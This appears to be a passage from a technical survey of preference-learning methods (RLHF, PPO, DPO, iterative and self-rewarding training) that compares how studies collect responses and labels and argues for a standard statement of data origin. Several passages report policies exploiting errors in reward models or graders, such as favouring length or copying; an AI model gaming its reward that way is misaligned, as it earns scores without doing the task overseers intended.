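The remedy is to have people compare the policy's current responses and to retrain the reward model on their labels. Ziegler and colleagues did this continuously, with people labelling new samples while the policy trained on 2 million of its own responses. After a fraction f of the run, the labellers had to have supplied 1 − (1 − f)² of the labels planned for the training period, so three-quarters were due by the halfway point. If they fell behind, training paused. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, starting afresh each time and using all the labels collected so far.

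For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues compared this policy with one whose reward model also learned from 60,000 labels, but all on the starting model's responses. People preferred the summaries from the policy with refreshed labels for 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit.) On an easier task, continuing a story in a happier or more descriptive style, refreshing made no clear difference with 5,000 labels. The summary result needs some caution because single runs varied a good deal. On Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to one trained with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time.

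Live human labelling also made bad labels harder to catch. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's work. Their Reddit summariser copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. They concluded that working in batches would be better: collect comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect more.

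Anthropic repeated such a cycle roughly once a week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of good responses in the training data. They therefore had people compare responses from the best policies so far, added the results to the old comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, they collected responses from several versions at once.

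Bai and colleagues checked that the benefit did not come just from more data by training two policies on about the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and 15,000 of responses from the refreshed policies. People clearly preferred the second policy. More labels can't explain that result, but the selected responses may account for part of it.

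Newer comparisons were also harder for the final reward model, which agreed with people on 74 per cent of pairs from the early models, 70 per cent of the selected pairs and 67 per cent of those from refreshed policies. As responses improve, the differences between them shrink, so each new label is probably noisier.

Old comparisons stay useful after a refresh. Meta also worked in weekly cycles for Llama 2, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout. Wolf and colleagues tested whether to keep old comparisons in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labelers and much smaller reward models learned from it. Over four rounds, reward models trained on the comparisons from every round did far better than those trained on only the latest round or on a fixed-size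 sample. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and the policies were still exploiting errors in the reward model after the fourth.

How often to refresh the policy that generates the responses depends mostly on how much compute each refresh takes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares three schedules for a 9-billion-parameter policy. In the first, the labeller judges only the starting model's responses. In the other two, it moves to a newer policy's responses after every 25,600 verdicts or after every 64. Shorter intervals help, but the 25,600-verdict schedule trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch each time, which soon takes too much compute. The 64-verdict schedule avoids this by making small changes to the existing models after each batch.

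With some further changes, the method needed fewer than 20,000 live labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000 stored ones. The full method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which responses to compare, so the tenfold saving isn't due to timing alone. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, labelled the responses and evaluated the results. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at 1 million labels, far beyond what they tested.

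### A small budget of expert feedback

For some tasks, very few people are qualified to judge responses. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how much a developer could achieve with a small number of expert gradings spread over the training run. For each grading, the expert critiques a single response and scores it out of 100. A weaker model, about as capable as the policy, learns to imitate these gradings and labels everything the policy trains on.

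The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using about 100,000 gradings. That raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this gain they could recover with methods that needed fewer expert gradings.

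| Grader that labels the policy's responses | Stories: expert gradings, share of gain | Plans: expert gradings, share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model with the expert's instructions | Only to decide when to stop, 8% | Only to decide when to stop, 39% |
| Weak model with a rubric, rewritten during training | About 50 times fewer, up to 35% | About 30 times fewer, about 35% |
| Weak model, fine-tuned repeatedly on new gradings | Up to 20 times fewer, about 80% | 10 times fewer, 100% |
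| The same, with more gradings | 3 times fewer, 100% | Also 100% |

The smallest fine-tuning budget for stories included 3,000 expert gradings of the starting model's stories, plus 1,500 of the current policy's stories every 500 training steps. The weak grader always labeled responses live, and its latest expert gradings were never more than 500 steps old.

To test the effect of distribution shift more directly, Ye and Benton saved the story grader from each round and used each one, frozen, to train a new policy from scratch. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round grader, trained only on the starting model's stories, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the starting model's, and the later graders did better only after several hundred steps of policy training. The later graders had also been trained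 on more gradings in total, but if quantity were the whole explanation, they should have done better on the early stories too.

The content of the feedback mattered as well as its timing. When Ye and Benton discarded the critiques and trained a grader only on the scores, the policy began exploiting the grader's errors within 200 steps in every round, even with the largest grading budget.

These figures measure how well a policy scores with the model that supplied the feedback, since that model also graded the final results. Each method had only one or two runs. Human experts would disagree with one another in ways that a single model does not, so the savings might well be smaller with people.

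### When the policy labels its own responses

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used no outside labeller after the initial fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair for DPO. The improved model then wrote and graded its own responses for the next round.

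The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 9.9 per cent before the first round of DPO to 15.4 per cent after it and 20.4 per cent after the second. Its agreement with human rankings of stored responses also rose, from 78.7 per cent to 80.4 and then 81.7, although it received no further human labels. This suggests that a labeller can improve without learning anything new from people, but the evidence is thin. The test set had 541 examples, so gains of one or two points could be partly noise. Most of the improvement in the model's judging came earlier, from the grading examples, which had raised its agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent.

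Over the same two rounds, the average response more than doubled in length, and the GPT-4 judge may have favoured longer responses. Gains in mathematics, code and reasoning were small, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics. This may be because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognise a correct solution either.

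In a simpler form of self-labelling, a policy can grow more confident without improving. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. When β is 1, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to the square of its current probability. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for responses A, B and C, the probability of C rises to 0.66 after one round and 0.87 after two, whether or not C is a good answer.

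The judge can also be a frozen copy of the starting model, as in one of the baselines in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026). Freezing the judge keeps it from drifting along with the policy, but also from improving. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that a judge that doesn't improve stops giving useful feedback, and that the policy may learn to exploit it. The survey describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, which trains the model to judge responses as well as write them.

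DICE, introduced by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, uses the implicit reward that DPO leaves behind. After an ordinary round of DPO on stored pairs, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a program scores each one by

β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − α · (length of y),

where π is the newly trained policy, π_ref is the reference from the previous round, and α sets a penalty for length. The best and worst responses form a pair for the next round.

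DICE's reward measures how much the last round of training changed a response's probability, rather than its current probability. Suppose DPO moved the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring length, DICE ranks C highest because its probability doubled, while a log-probability reward would rank A highest. DICE therefore applies the preferences in the stored labels to new responses, much as a reward model would.

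Chen and colleagues compared DICE with two alternatives for models that had already been trained with DPO. The percentages are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Labels used for further DPO | Zephyr 7B, rounds 1 and 2 | Llama 3 8B, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| The stored labels again | 13.4%, then 5.0% | 20.2%, then 21.0% |
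| Scores from prompting the policy as a judge | 15.4%, then 14.1% | 20.3%, then 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0%, then 20.7% | 25.1%, then 27.6% |

The length penalty accounts for much of DICE's improvement. Without it, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE also mixes stored pairs into each round to keep the policy from relying entirely on its own labels. Without either addition, its first round on Zephyr reached only 13.3 per cent, which is worse than prompting the policy as a judge. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, so the stored labels seem to support only limited further training.

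### Giving old responses new labels

Relabelling keeps the responses and changes the labeller. A developer might do it to apply a new standard or to replace simple choices between responses with graded scores. It can correct the labels in an old dataset or add detail to them, but without new responses the dataset still can't be extended to cover what the policy now generates.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used ten language models to relabel stored pairs of responses that people had already compared. Each model both scored the responses separately and chose between them. Scoring agreed with the human labels more often than choosing did, for every model and dataset with usable results. On a harmlessness dataset, Llama 3.1 405B matched the human label 82 per cent of the time when it scored and 60 per cent when it chose. Naming the model therefore does not fully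 describe the source of a label, since the same model can label the same pair differently depending on the prompt.

If a model agrees with the original labellers on 75 per cent of pairs, which is a good rate, using it to relabel 100,000 pairs would still reverse 25,000 labels. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether those reversals are errors by the model, errors by the original labellers or reasonable differences of taste.

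Relabelling can also serve as a filter. Yuan and colleagues made their grading examples by having a fine-tuned model score human-written responses that people had already ranked, and kept only the gradings that reproduced the human ranking. Chen and colleagues used relabelling to compare labellers. On 500 pairs written by the Zephyr policy, DICE's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same stored data.

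### Which combinations occur

A response must exist before it can be labeled, so a response generated during training can't have a label collected before training. Apart from this constraint, the source of the responses and the timing of the labels can vary independently.

| Response source | Labeller and timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | People, before training | DPO as first described |
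| Reference policy | People, during training | Some of Ziegler and colleagues' comparisons |
| Other policy | People, before training | DPO on a public dataset |
| Other policy | Language model, after people had labelled the pairs | He and colleagues' relabelling |
| Current policy | Frozen reward model, during training | PPO |
| Current policy | Language-model judge, during training | Guo and colleagues' online DPO |
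| Current policy | The policy itself, between rounds | Self-rewarding models |

The second row is unusual, but Ziegler and colleagues provide an example. To track progress, they showed people two responses from the starting model alongside two from the current policy, then added the judgments to the reward model's training data. People were therefore giving new labels to new responses from an old model. DICE also mixes timings, since its best-performing training set on Zephyr was half stored pairs and half new pairs that the policy had labelled.

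Direct methods rarely have a person compare every training pair as the policy generates it, because this takes too much work. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in their policy's behaviour after about 2,000 updates, which used about 256,000 samples. At one minute per comparison, labelling these would take more than 4,000 hours, and training would have to wait for each batch of labels. A reward model reduces this work because people need to label only a fraction of what the policy generates.

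A very large language-model judge raises a milder version of the same problem. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found running such a judge inside PPO takes a lot of computation, and they avoid much of it by labelling between rounds. People probably relabel old datasets less often than models do because a developer paying for new human verdicts usually gets more value from comparisons of the current policy's responses.

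## Where common methods fall, and the names papers give them

Response source, response lag, labeller and label timing describe the data behind most preference learning methods. The table below gives them for ten methods, along with the names researchers use. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an open recipe for iterative DPO, one of these methods. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later version that trains in batches. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers.

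| Method | Response source | Lag in updates | Labeller | Label timing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a frozen reward model | Current policy | 0 to about 3 | Reward model fitted to stored human labels | During training | Guo and colleagues: online. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*: offline. Tajwar and colleagues: offline model-based RL |
| RLHF with refreshed human labels | Current policy | 0 to about 3 | Reward model retrained on new human labels | During training | Dong and colleagues: online iterative RLHF |
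| DPO on a public dataset | Usually an other policy | Not meaningful | People or a language model | Before training | Guo and colleagues: offline, off-policy |
| SLiC on stored pairs | Other or reference policy | Up to the whole run, if the starting model wrote them | Usually people | Before training | Guo and colleagues: offline, off-policy |
| RSO | Reference policy, filtered | Up to the whole run | Frozen reward model | Before training | Guo and colleagues: online, on-policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*: offline |
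| Iterative DPO | Current policy | 0 to the length of a round | Frozen reward model | Between rounds | Dong and colleagues: online. Guo and colleagues: online, on-policy |
| Self-Rewarding | Current policy | 0 to the length of a round | The policy itself | Between rounds | Guo and colleagues: online feedback |
| Online DPO with a live judge | Current policy | 0 | Language-model judge | During training | Guo and colleagues: online, on-policy |
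| GRPO with a checker | Current policy | 0 to a few | Rule-based checker | During training | Raheja and Pochhi: online. Zhao and colleagues: on-policy |
| Batched DPO, 2026 | Current policy | 0 to the updates per batch | An idealised labeller that follows the true preferences | After each batch | Kim and colleagues: online, on-policy, "only partially online" |

Papers have used both "online" and "offline" for PPO with a frozen reward model, and for RSO. DPO and SLiC have the same entries when they train on the same stored pairs, because they differ only in the loss. The loss also doesn't determine where the data comes from. Guo and colleagues ran DPO, IPO and SLiC with a live judge, which puts all three in the row for online DPO.

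The checker in the GRPO row passes or fails each response separately, and GRPO compares that result with the average across responses to the same prompt. If two of eight answers to an arithmetic problem pass, training raises the probability of those two and lowers that of the other six. The lag in this row is also a choice, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that trains on samples from an older policy.

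### The iterative DPO loop

Iterative DPO repeats a cycle of writing, labelling and training. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds on their own fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, with 20,000 prompts in each round:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, to make them more varied. (The paper gives the number as 8 in one place and 16 in another.)
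2. A frozen reward model, which learned from public comparison datasets, scores every response.
3. A program pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and drops the pair if the two are identical.
4. The policy trains on these pairs for two passes with the DPO loss. The reference is the starting model, and β is 0.1.
5. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

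At the end, the developers keep whichever round's policy does best on a validation set.

Dong and colleagues had also trained a model that compares two responses directly, but they used the scoring model in the loop. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations, whereas comparing every pair among them takes 28. A length penalty is also easy to subtract from a score.

With 128 pairs in each update, two passes over 20,000 pairs take about 312 updates, so the lag rises from 0 to roughly 310 and returns to 0 when the next round begins. If the starting model had answered all 60,000 prompts in one round, the lag would have reached about 940.

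The name "iterative DPO" covers several versions of this loop. In Dong and colleagues' written algorithm, each round trains on all the pairs collected so far. If each round also restarts from the initial model, the three rounds use 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in total. In their experiments, each round continued from the previous round's policy instead. They report that this used the same data in a different order and halved the training time, as one would expect if each round trained only on its own 20,000 pairs.

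Restarting also changes the response source. In the third round, a policy that has had two rounds of training generates the responses, but the copy that learns from them has had none. The first policy isn't an earlier version of that copy, so it counts as another policy, even though both belong to the same project.

Another difference is the reference. Dong and colleagues keep the starting model throughout, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant that uses the previous round's policy. If every round reaches its optimum, the first two rounds of that variant give

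π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) and π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β).

If the reference moves, meaning each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the policy after k rounds matches the target of a single run with β/k. Suppose responses A and B have rewards 1 and 0, the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. With a moving reference, the probability of A rises to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95, whereas with a fixed reference the target stays at 0.73 in every round. Two papers can therefore both report three rounds of iterative DPO with the same β but apply very different penalties for leaving the starting model.

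### Whether a frozen reward model makes PPO online

Guo and colleagues call learning online if the responses are "generated by the current policy" and a preference function gives feedback on them during training. The function can be a person, a reward model or a language-model judge, so the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is always online by this definition. Gao and colleagues consider only the feedback. They call learning online if training can query "the preference oracle r or its approximator". A reward model is such an approximator, so the same stage is online by their definition too. Raheja and Pochhi also list PPO as online.

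The best reason for this convention is that it separates methods by whether the policy gets feedback on its current behaviour during training. If the policy starts ending every answer with a question, the next batch will contain such answers and the reward model will score them. Training on stored pairs provides no scores for these new answers. The convention also matters to engineers, because a run that is online in this sense has to generate text and keep a labeller available throughout.

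*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* defines offline learning differently, as "learning without further querying the human feedback". It therefore counts PPO with a fixed reward model, RSO, and RAFT (which repeatedly fine-tunes a policy on its own highest-scoring responses) as offline, even though a model writes new responses in all three. Tajwar and colleagues use the term "offline model-based reinforcement learning" for a similar reason, since a model learned from stored data supplies the rewards.

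This convention classifies methods by their evidence about human preferences. A frozen reward model adds no human judgments to the comparisons it was trained on, however many responses it scores, so a researcher who wants to know how many human judgments a method needs should count PPO with a frozen reward model as offline.

Tajwar and colleagues call best-of-N "online" when the policy keeps producing new candidates, even if a frozen reward model ranks them. They call DPO and IPO on stored pairs "fully offline". Their paper uses "offline" for the labels in one phrase and for the responses in another. Each use is clear in context, but a reader checking whether PPO is online will find support for both answers.

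It is harder to tell how Dong and colleagues would classify PPO with a frozen reward model, because they do not apply "online" or "offline" directly to ordinary PPO. They say that in offline learning "we cannot further query the preference oracle", and they introduce the oracle as a stand-in for a human rater. By that definition, PPO with a frozen reward model is offline. But they call their own loop "online iterative RLHF" even though a frozen reward model supplies all its labels. If the reward model can serve as the oracle, as it does in their loop, PPO is online too.

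*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* and the later *RLHF Workflow* share lead authors, including Xiong and Dong, but label similar methods differently. The earlier paper classes multi-step RSO as offline. This method approaches the optimal policy through a series of intermediate targets, using samples from one to approximate the next, with a frozen reward model doing the filtering throughout. *RLHF Workflow* calls a similar loop with a frozen reward model online.

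In the later paper, Dong and colleagues use a reward model to approximate continuous human labelling, which they say is too expensive for most open-source projects. They name the loop after the human labelling it imitates. The reward model was trained on a broad collection of public datasets, but the policy's set of preference pairs starts out empty, so every label in it is new.

The experiments in the earlier paper similarly replace the human labellers with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The offline run has 77,000 comparisons from the start. A second run starts with 25,000 and can obtain 52,000 more during training, for the same total. UltraRM labels the data for both runs and does not change. Its labels count as human feedback because the experiment gives it that role, whereas labels from a reward model fitted to UltraRM's labels count as "pseudo-labels". To tell whether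 a frozen reward model makes learning online, one has to know whose preferences the experiment treats as the truth, because the network's design and training date aren't enough to decide it.

The choice of convention affects practical advice. Suppose a paper reports that "online data" helps, where "online" means that the current policy generates the responses and a frozen reward model scores them. A developer who takes "online" to mean new human judgments might hire labellers because of an experiment that used no new human labels.

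### Why Guo and colleagues mark RSO as on-policy

Guo and colleagues include a table showing whether six methods use on-policy generation and online feedback. They mark DPO, IPO and SLiC on stored pairs as using neither, and RSO, iterative DPO and their own method as using both.

The terms "on-policy" and "online" almost always apply to the same pairs because of how they are defined. A pair is on-policy if the current policy wrote both responses, and online if a preference function also labels them during training. A response that the policy has just written can't already have a label, so an on-policy pair is normally online too. The exception is the first update on stored responses from the starting model. The policy has not yet changed, so these pairs are on-policy even though they may already have labels.

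The definitions also leave out the combination of a live label and an old response. Such a pair isn't online, because the current policy didn't write it, and it isn't offline, because the label didn't exist before training. A developer would produce such pairs by relabelling stored responses partway through training. Gao and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it depends only on when the feedback arrives. Under it, the pair is online and off-policy, a combination they describe as possible but rare.

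RSO should have two crosses because it fails both of Guo and colleagues' tests. The starting model writes the responses, and the reward model filters and labels them before the policy begins training. Guo and colleagues state in their appendix that data from the starting model are off-policy, because the policy keeps changing after training begins.

The ticks make more sense as a description of the policy that RSO aims for. Guo and colleagues explain that RSO uses a reward model to sample from the optimal policy, and a successful run ends near that policy. In the earlier example, filtering cut the share of response A from 60 to 20 per cent. The policy still writes A 60 per cent of the time at the first update, but its probabilities come to match the filtered data if training succeeds, so the ticks describe the end of a successful run better than its beginning. Unfiltered responses from the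 starting model match the policy at first, but less so as training changes the policy.

Correcting the two ticks wouldn't weaken the case for Guo and colleagues' method. They present it as the only one of the six methods that gets live labels on new responses without a reward model, and RSO already has a cross because it needs one.

Iterative DPO meets the definition of on-policy only at the start of each round. In Dong and colleagues' version, responses are on-policy for the first of about 312 updates in a round and off-policy for the rest.

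In its experiment with GPT-2 Large, the paper uses "online" in yet another sense, to mean only that the model under study wrote the text. The figure therefore labels GPT-2's stored responses "online" and the response from PaLM 2-S "offline", although the PaLM response was generated specially for the experiment.

Other papers also use "online" mainly to describe which model writes the responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "online policy" to mean the current policy. In its online version of IPO, this policy writes both responses and a trained preference model labels them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts online learning, which uses samples from the policy being trained, with offline learning, which "only uses fixed samples from" the reference policy.

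Hu and colleagues' definition suits their theory, which assumes throughout that the reference policy generated the training pairs. But it doesn't cover the common case where a developer runs DPO on a public dataset. Neither the current policy nor the reference policy generated those responses, so the method is neither online nor offline under this definition.

Calandriello and colleagues also introduce IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference. If the mixture were a plain average, and the two models gave response A probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, it would produce A 40 per cent of the time. Neither model has that distribution, so the source is strictly an "other policy". That label alone would hide how closely the mixture is tied to both models, so a useful description would name them and give the mixing weight.

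### Responses from the starting model

Guo et al. and Gao et al. both say that responses from the starting model become off-policy once training begins, because the policy is no longer the model that generated them.

Some later work on DPO seems to use "on-policy" for exactly these responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares two on-policy candidates with two off-policy candidates for each of 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It tests which candidates are more probable under the initial policy, the model that training starts from. The on-policy candidates tended to be more probable for every initial policy tested. This suggests that the initial policy wrote them, although a probability test can't establish authorship.

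There are good reasons to use "on-policy" in the looser sense. A developer preparing to run DPO often has to choose between downloading other models' responses and generating new ones with the model to be trained. "On-policy" is a short name for the second option, and it is accurate at the first update. In a short run, it may stay roughly accurate, because the policy may not move far from the model that generated the responses.

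Iterative DPO also makes the strict rule hard to apply consistently. Its first round is DPO on labelled responses from the starting model. If iterative DPO deserves the tick that Guo and colleagues give it, so does a run that stops after one round, yet their appendix calls the data in such a run off-policy. Setting a maximum lag for "on-policy" could resolve this, but these papers do not set one, and the lag itself is more informative than either label.

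*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) stretches the term much further. It covers models that write code and learn from stored human solutions with rewards attached, not from preference pairs. The paper argues that "offline training is effectively on-policy" in this setting because people wrote both the pretraining data and the stored solutions, so the policy should still produce solutions similar to the human ones.

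The argument has some force, since a policy-gradient method needs data that resemble the policy's output, and a shared origin makes some resemblance likely. But a pretrained model has learned from an enormous number of authors. It may strongly favour one style of solution to a given problem while the stored programs use several others, and later fine-tuning can narrow its style further. The paper limits its claim to samples for which the assumption holds. Since no version of the policy wrote these samples, it would be clearer to call them "close to the policy" and report a measured distance.

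### Rounds and batches

"Iterative" and "batch" describe how often a process repeats without specifying which part repeats. In RLHF with refreshed human labels, people judge new responses in every round. In Dong and colleagues' loop, the responses are new in each round but the labeller stays the same. Collecting new human labels for the same responses in every round would also be iterative.

"Batch" is also ambiguous in reinforcement learning more broadly. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, notes that some researchers use it to mean "offline", while others use it for learning in rounds that "still gathers new data". The thesis avoids the word and reserves "offline" for learning from a fixed dataset alone.

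Kim and colleagues address this ambiguity in a footnote, where they call methods that write and label a new batch after each model update "only partially online" and add that such methods may use on-policy data, off-policy data or both. In the version they analyse, the policy writes a batch of pairs, an idealised labeller judges them, and training finds the policy with the lowest DPO loss on that batch alone. The new policy then writes the next batch. They title this algorithm *Online Direct Preference Optimization* and call it on-policy DPO in the text.

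"Partially online" could describe almost anything between one update per batch and a single batch for the whole run, because nearly every practical method works in batches and no set number of updates per batch marks where a method stops being fully online. Guo and colleagues' online DPO generates and labels 128 pairs before each update, PPO often makes a few updates per batch, and Dong and colleagues make about 312 per round. The argument for the term is that the policy gets no feedback on its new behaviour until the batch is finished, so if it picks up a bad habit early in a long batch, no labeller sees the result until the next one.

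### How surveys classify the methods

Gao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to their 2024 survey that discussions of online and offline learning "lack a unified definition". They note that some studies class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline, because an unchanging model can't fully represent the environment. For simplicity, they treat the reward model's output as a signal from the environment, which makes RLHF online. Surveys from 2026 still don't share a common scheme.

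| Survey | Main division | PPO with a frozen reward model | DPO on stored pairs | DPO on newly written responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Model, data, feedback and algorithm | Online | Offline | Online |
| Raheja and Pochhi, 2026 | Preference model, regularisation and data distribution | Online | Offline | Hybrid |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Whether the current model wrote the text | On-policy | Off-policy | In between |

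Gao and colleagues separate the data from the algorithm, and they write in the main text of their survey that DPO can be online if an evaluator judges responses as the policy generates them. In the appendix, they call methods like RLHF online and DPO offline, without adding that this applies only to how these methods are usually run. Someone who reads only the appendix would learn the method-based division that the survey was meant to replace.

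Raheja and Pochhi treat "online" as equivalent to "on-policy" and "offline" to "off-policy". This simple scheme works for the two most familiar cases, PPO and DPO on stored pairs, but it doesn't cover live labels on old responses. The survey presents data distribution as independent of the other design choices, but its summary table gives each method a single data label. The table lists both DPO and SimPO, a direct method that needs no reference policy, as offline, although either loss could train on new pairs. The text does allow for this for iterative DPO, which it describes as turning DPO into an online algorithm.

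The same table assigns GRPO the Bradley-Terry preference model. That fits GRPO when it uses a reward model trained on comparisons, but a checker that tests whether an answer equals 12 involves no model of preferences. Again, because the table has one row per method, it doesn't show that the labeller can vary.

Zhao and colleagues classify methods first by who wrote the text, and treat the form of the feedback as secondary. They distinguish this division, between on-policy and off-policy learning, from the one between online and offline learning, which they say usually concerns whether learning uses a fixed dataset or continues to interact with an environment. They compare their work with eight groups of earlier surveys and find none that uses on-policy and off-policy learning as its main division.

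Their scheme is the clearest of the three about response source, but it is less clear about where the labels come from. It classes both PPO with a frozen reward model and RLHF with refreshed human labels as on-policy learning from rewards, even though only the second collects new human judgments. It also groups off-policy responses from an earlier version of the policy with those from an unrelated teacher. Zhao and colleagues say their categories describe a method's main tendency and aren't fixed labels. This level of detail is reasonable for a survey of all post-training, but someone comparing two preference learning experiments needs more.

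*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* also divides methods into on-policy and off-policy. It then separates off-policy methods that use outside demonstrations from those designed to keep training stable on stale data. This roughly matches the distinction between responses from other policies and responses from older versions of the current one.

### A one-line statement of data origin

Authors could avoid most of these conflicts by stating the origin of their data directly, in a fixed order:

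*Responses: writer, selection, lag. Labels: labeller, timing, source of evidence about preferences. Reference: model, and whether it changes.*

Here is how the line would read for five of the methods.

| Method | Statement of data origin |
|---|---|
| PPO with a frozen reward model | Responses: current policy, unfiltered, lag 0 to 3. Labels: reward model, live, from human comparisons collected before training. Reference: starting model, fixed. |
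| DPO on a public dataset | Responses: several other models, selection unknown, no lag. Labels: people, stored, their own judgments. Reference: starting model, fixed. |
| RSO | Responses: starting model, 8 accepted from 64, lag up to the whole run. Labels: reward model, stored, from earlier human comparisons. Reference: starting model, fixed. |
| Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO | Responses: current policy, best and worst of 8, lag 0 to about 310. Labels: reward model, live between rounds, from public comparison datasets. Reference: starting model, fixed. |
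| Guo and colleagues' online DPO | Responses: current policy, two samples at temperature 0.9, lag 0. Labels: PaLM 2-L as judge, live, from the judge's own training. Reference: starting model, fixed. |

Each statement has fewer than 30 words, short enough for a table caption or the first paragraph of a methods section. Readers can still apply their own convention, calling PPO offline because its human comparisons date from before training, or online because the current policy's responses are generated and labeled during training. "Unknown" has to be an acceptable entry, because many public datasets don't record which model wrote each response.

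Specialists may object that they don't need the extra line. A researcher who reads "online DPO" will usually understand that the policy generates new responses during training, and most papers describe their procedure somewhere. Reinforcement learning researchers have also long used "on-policy" and "offline" productively without it. Replacing the terms would make it harder to find earlier work and to connect results about language models with older theory.

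That is a good reason to keep the old terms in method names and in discussions where one definition clearly applies. It is less persuasive for tables and abstracts, which readers often see without the definitions. A single paper can also use the terms inconsistently. Guo and colleagues define their terms carefully but still give RSO two ticks that the definitions rule out. Gao and colleagues say in one place that DPO can be online and in another that it is offline. A line stating that the starting model wrote RSO's responses before training would have made the first inconsistency easy to catch.

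## What changes when a reward-model method is compared with a direct one

Researchers compare PPO with DPO partly to find out whether a reward model and reinforcement learning are worth the extra work. The usual argument is that PPO's policy scores higher than DPO's and the two methods differ only in how they optimise the policy, so the reward model or the reinforcement learning must be responsible.

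Comparing PPO with DPO usually changes more than the loss, even when both runs begin with the same model and the same labelled comparisons and, in theory, maximise the same objective. For the sky question, DPO trains on responses A and B, which existed before training, and on a person's stored verdict. PPO trains on response C, which the policy has just written, and on a score that a reward model gives it during training. The response source, the labeller, the timing of the label and the loss all differ between the runs, and any of them could explain a difference in the results.

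In an appendix to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) write that recent studies show online methods "such as PPO" consistently outperforming offline ones like DPO, citing work by Tang and colleagues. But in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe that work as testing a single loss, IPO, on static data and on data that changed during training. On that description, it is evidence about the data rather than about PPO. Alfano and colleagues do attribute the advantage to on-policy sampling, which is a property of the responses, but a reader who remembers only that PPO beat DPO will credit the algorithm.

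### Separating the responses from the loss

A two-by-two design would separate two of the changes, the responses and the loss. The same reward model would label the responses in every cell, so nothing else would vary.

| Responses | DPO loss | Policy-gradient loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | DPO on stored pairs | Rarely run |
| New, from the current policy | Online or iterative DPO | PPO |

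The usual comparison runs diagonally, from the top left cell to the bottom right. A study that also fills the bottom left cell can split the difference into two parts:

PPO − stored DPO = (online DPO − stored DPO) + (PPO − online DPO).

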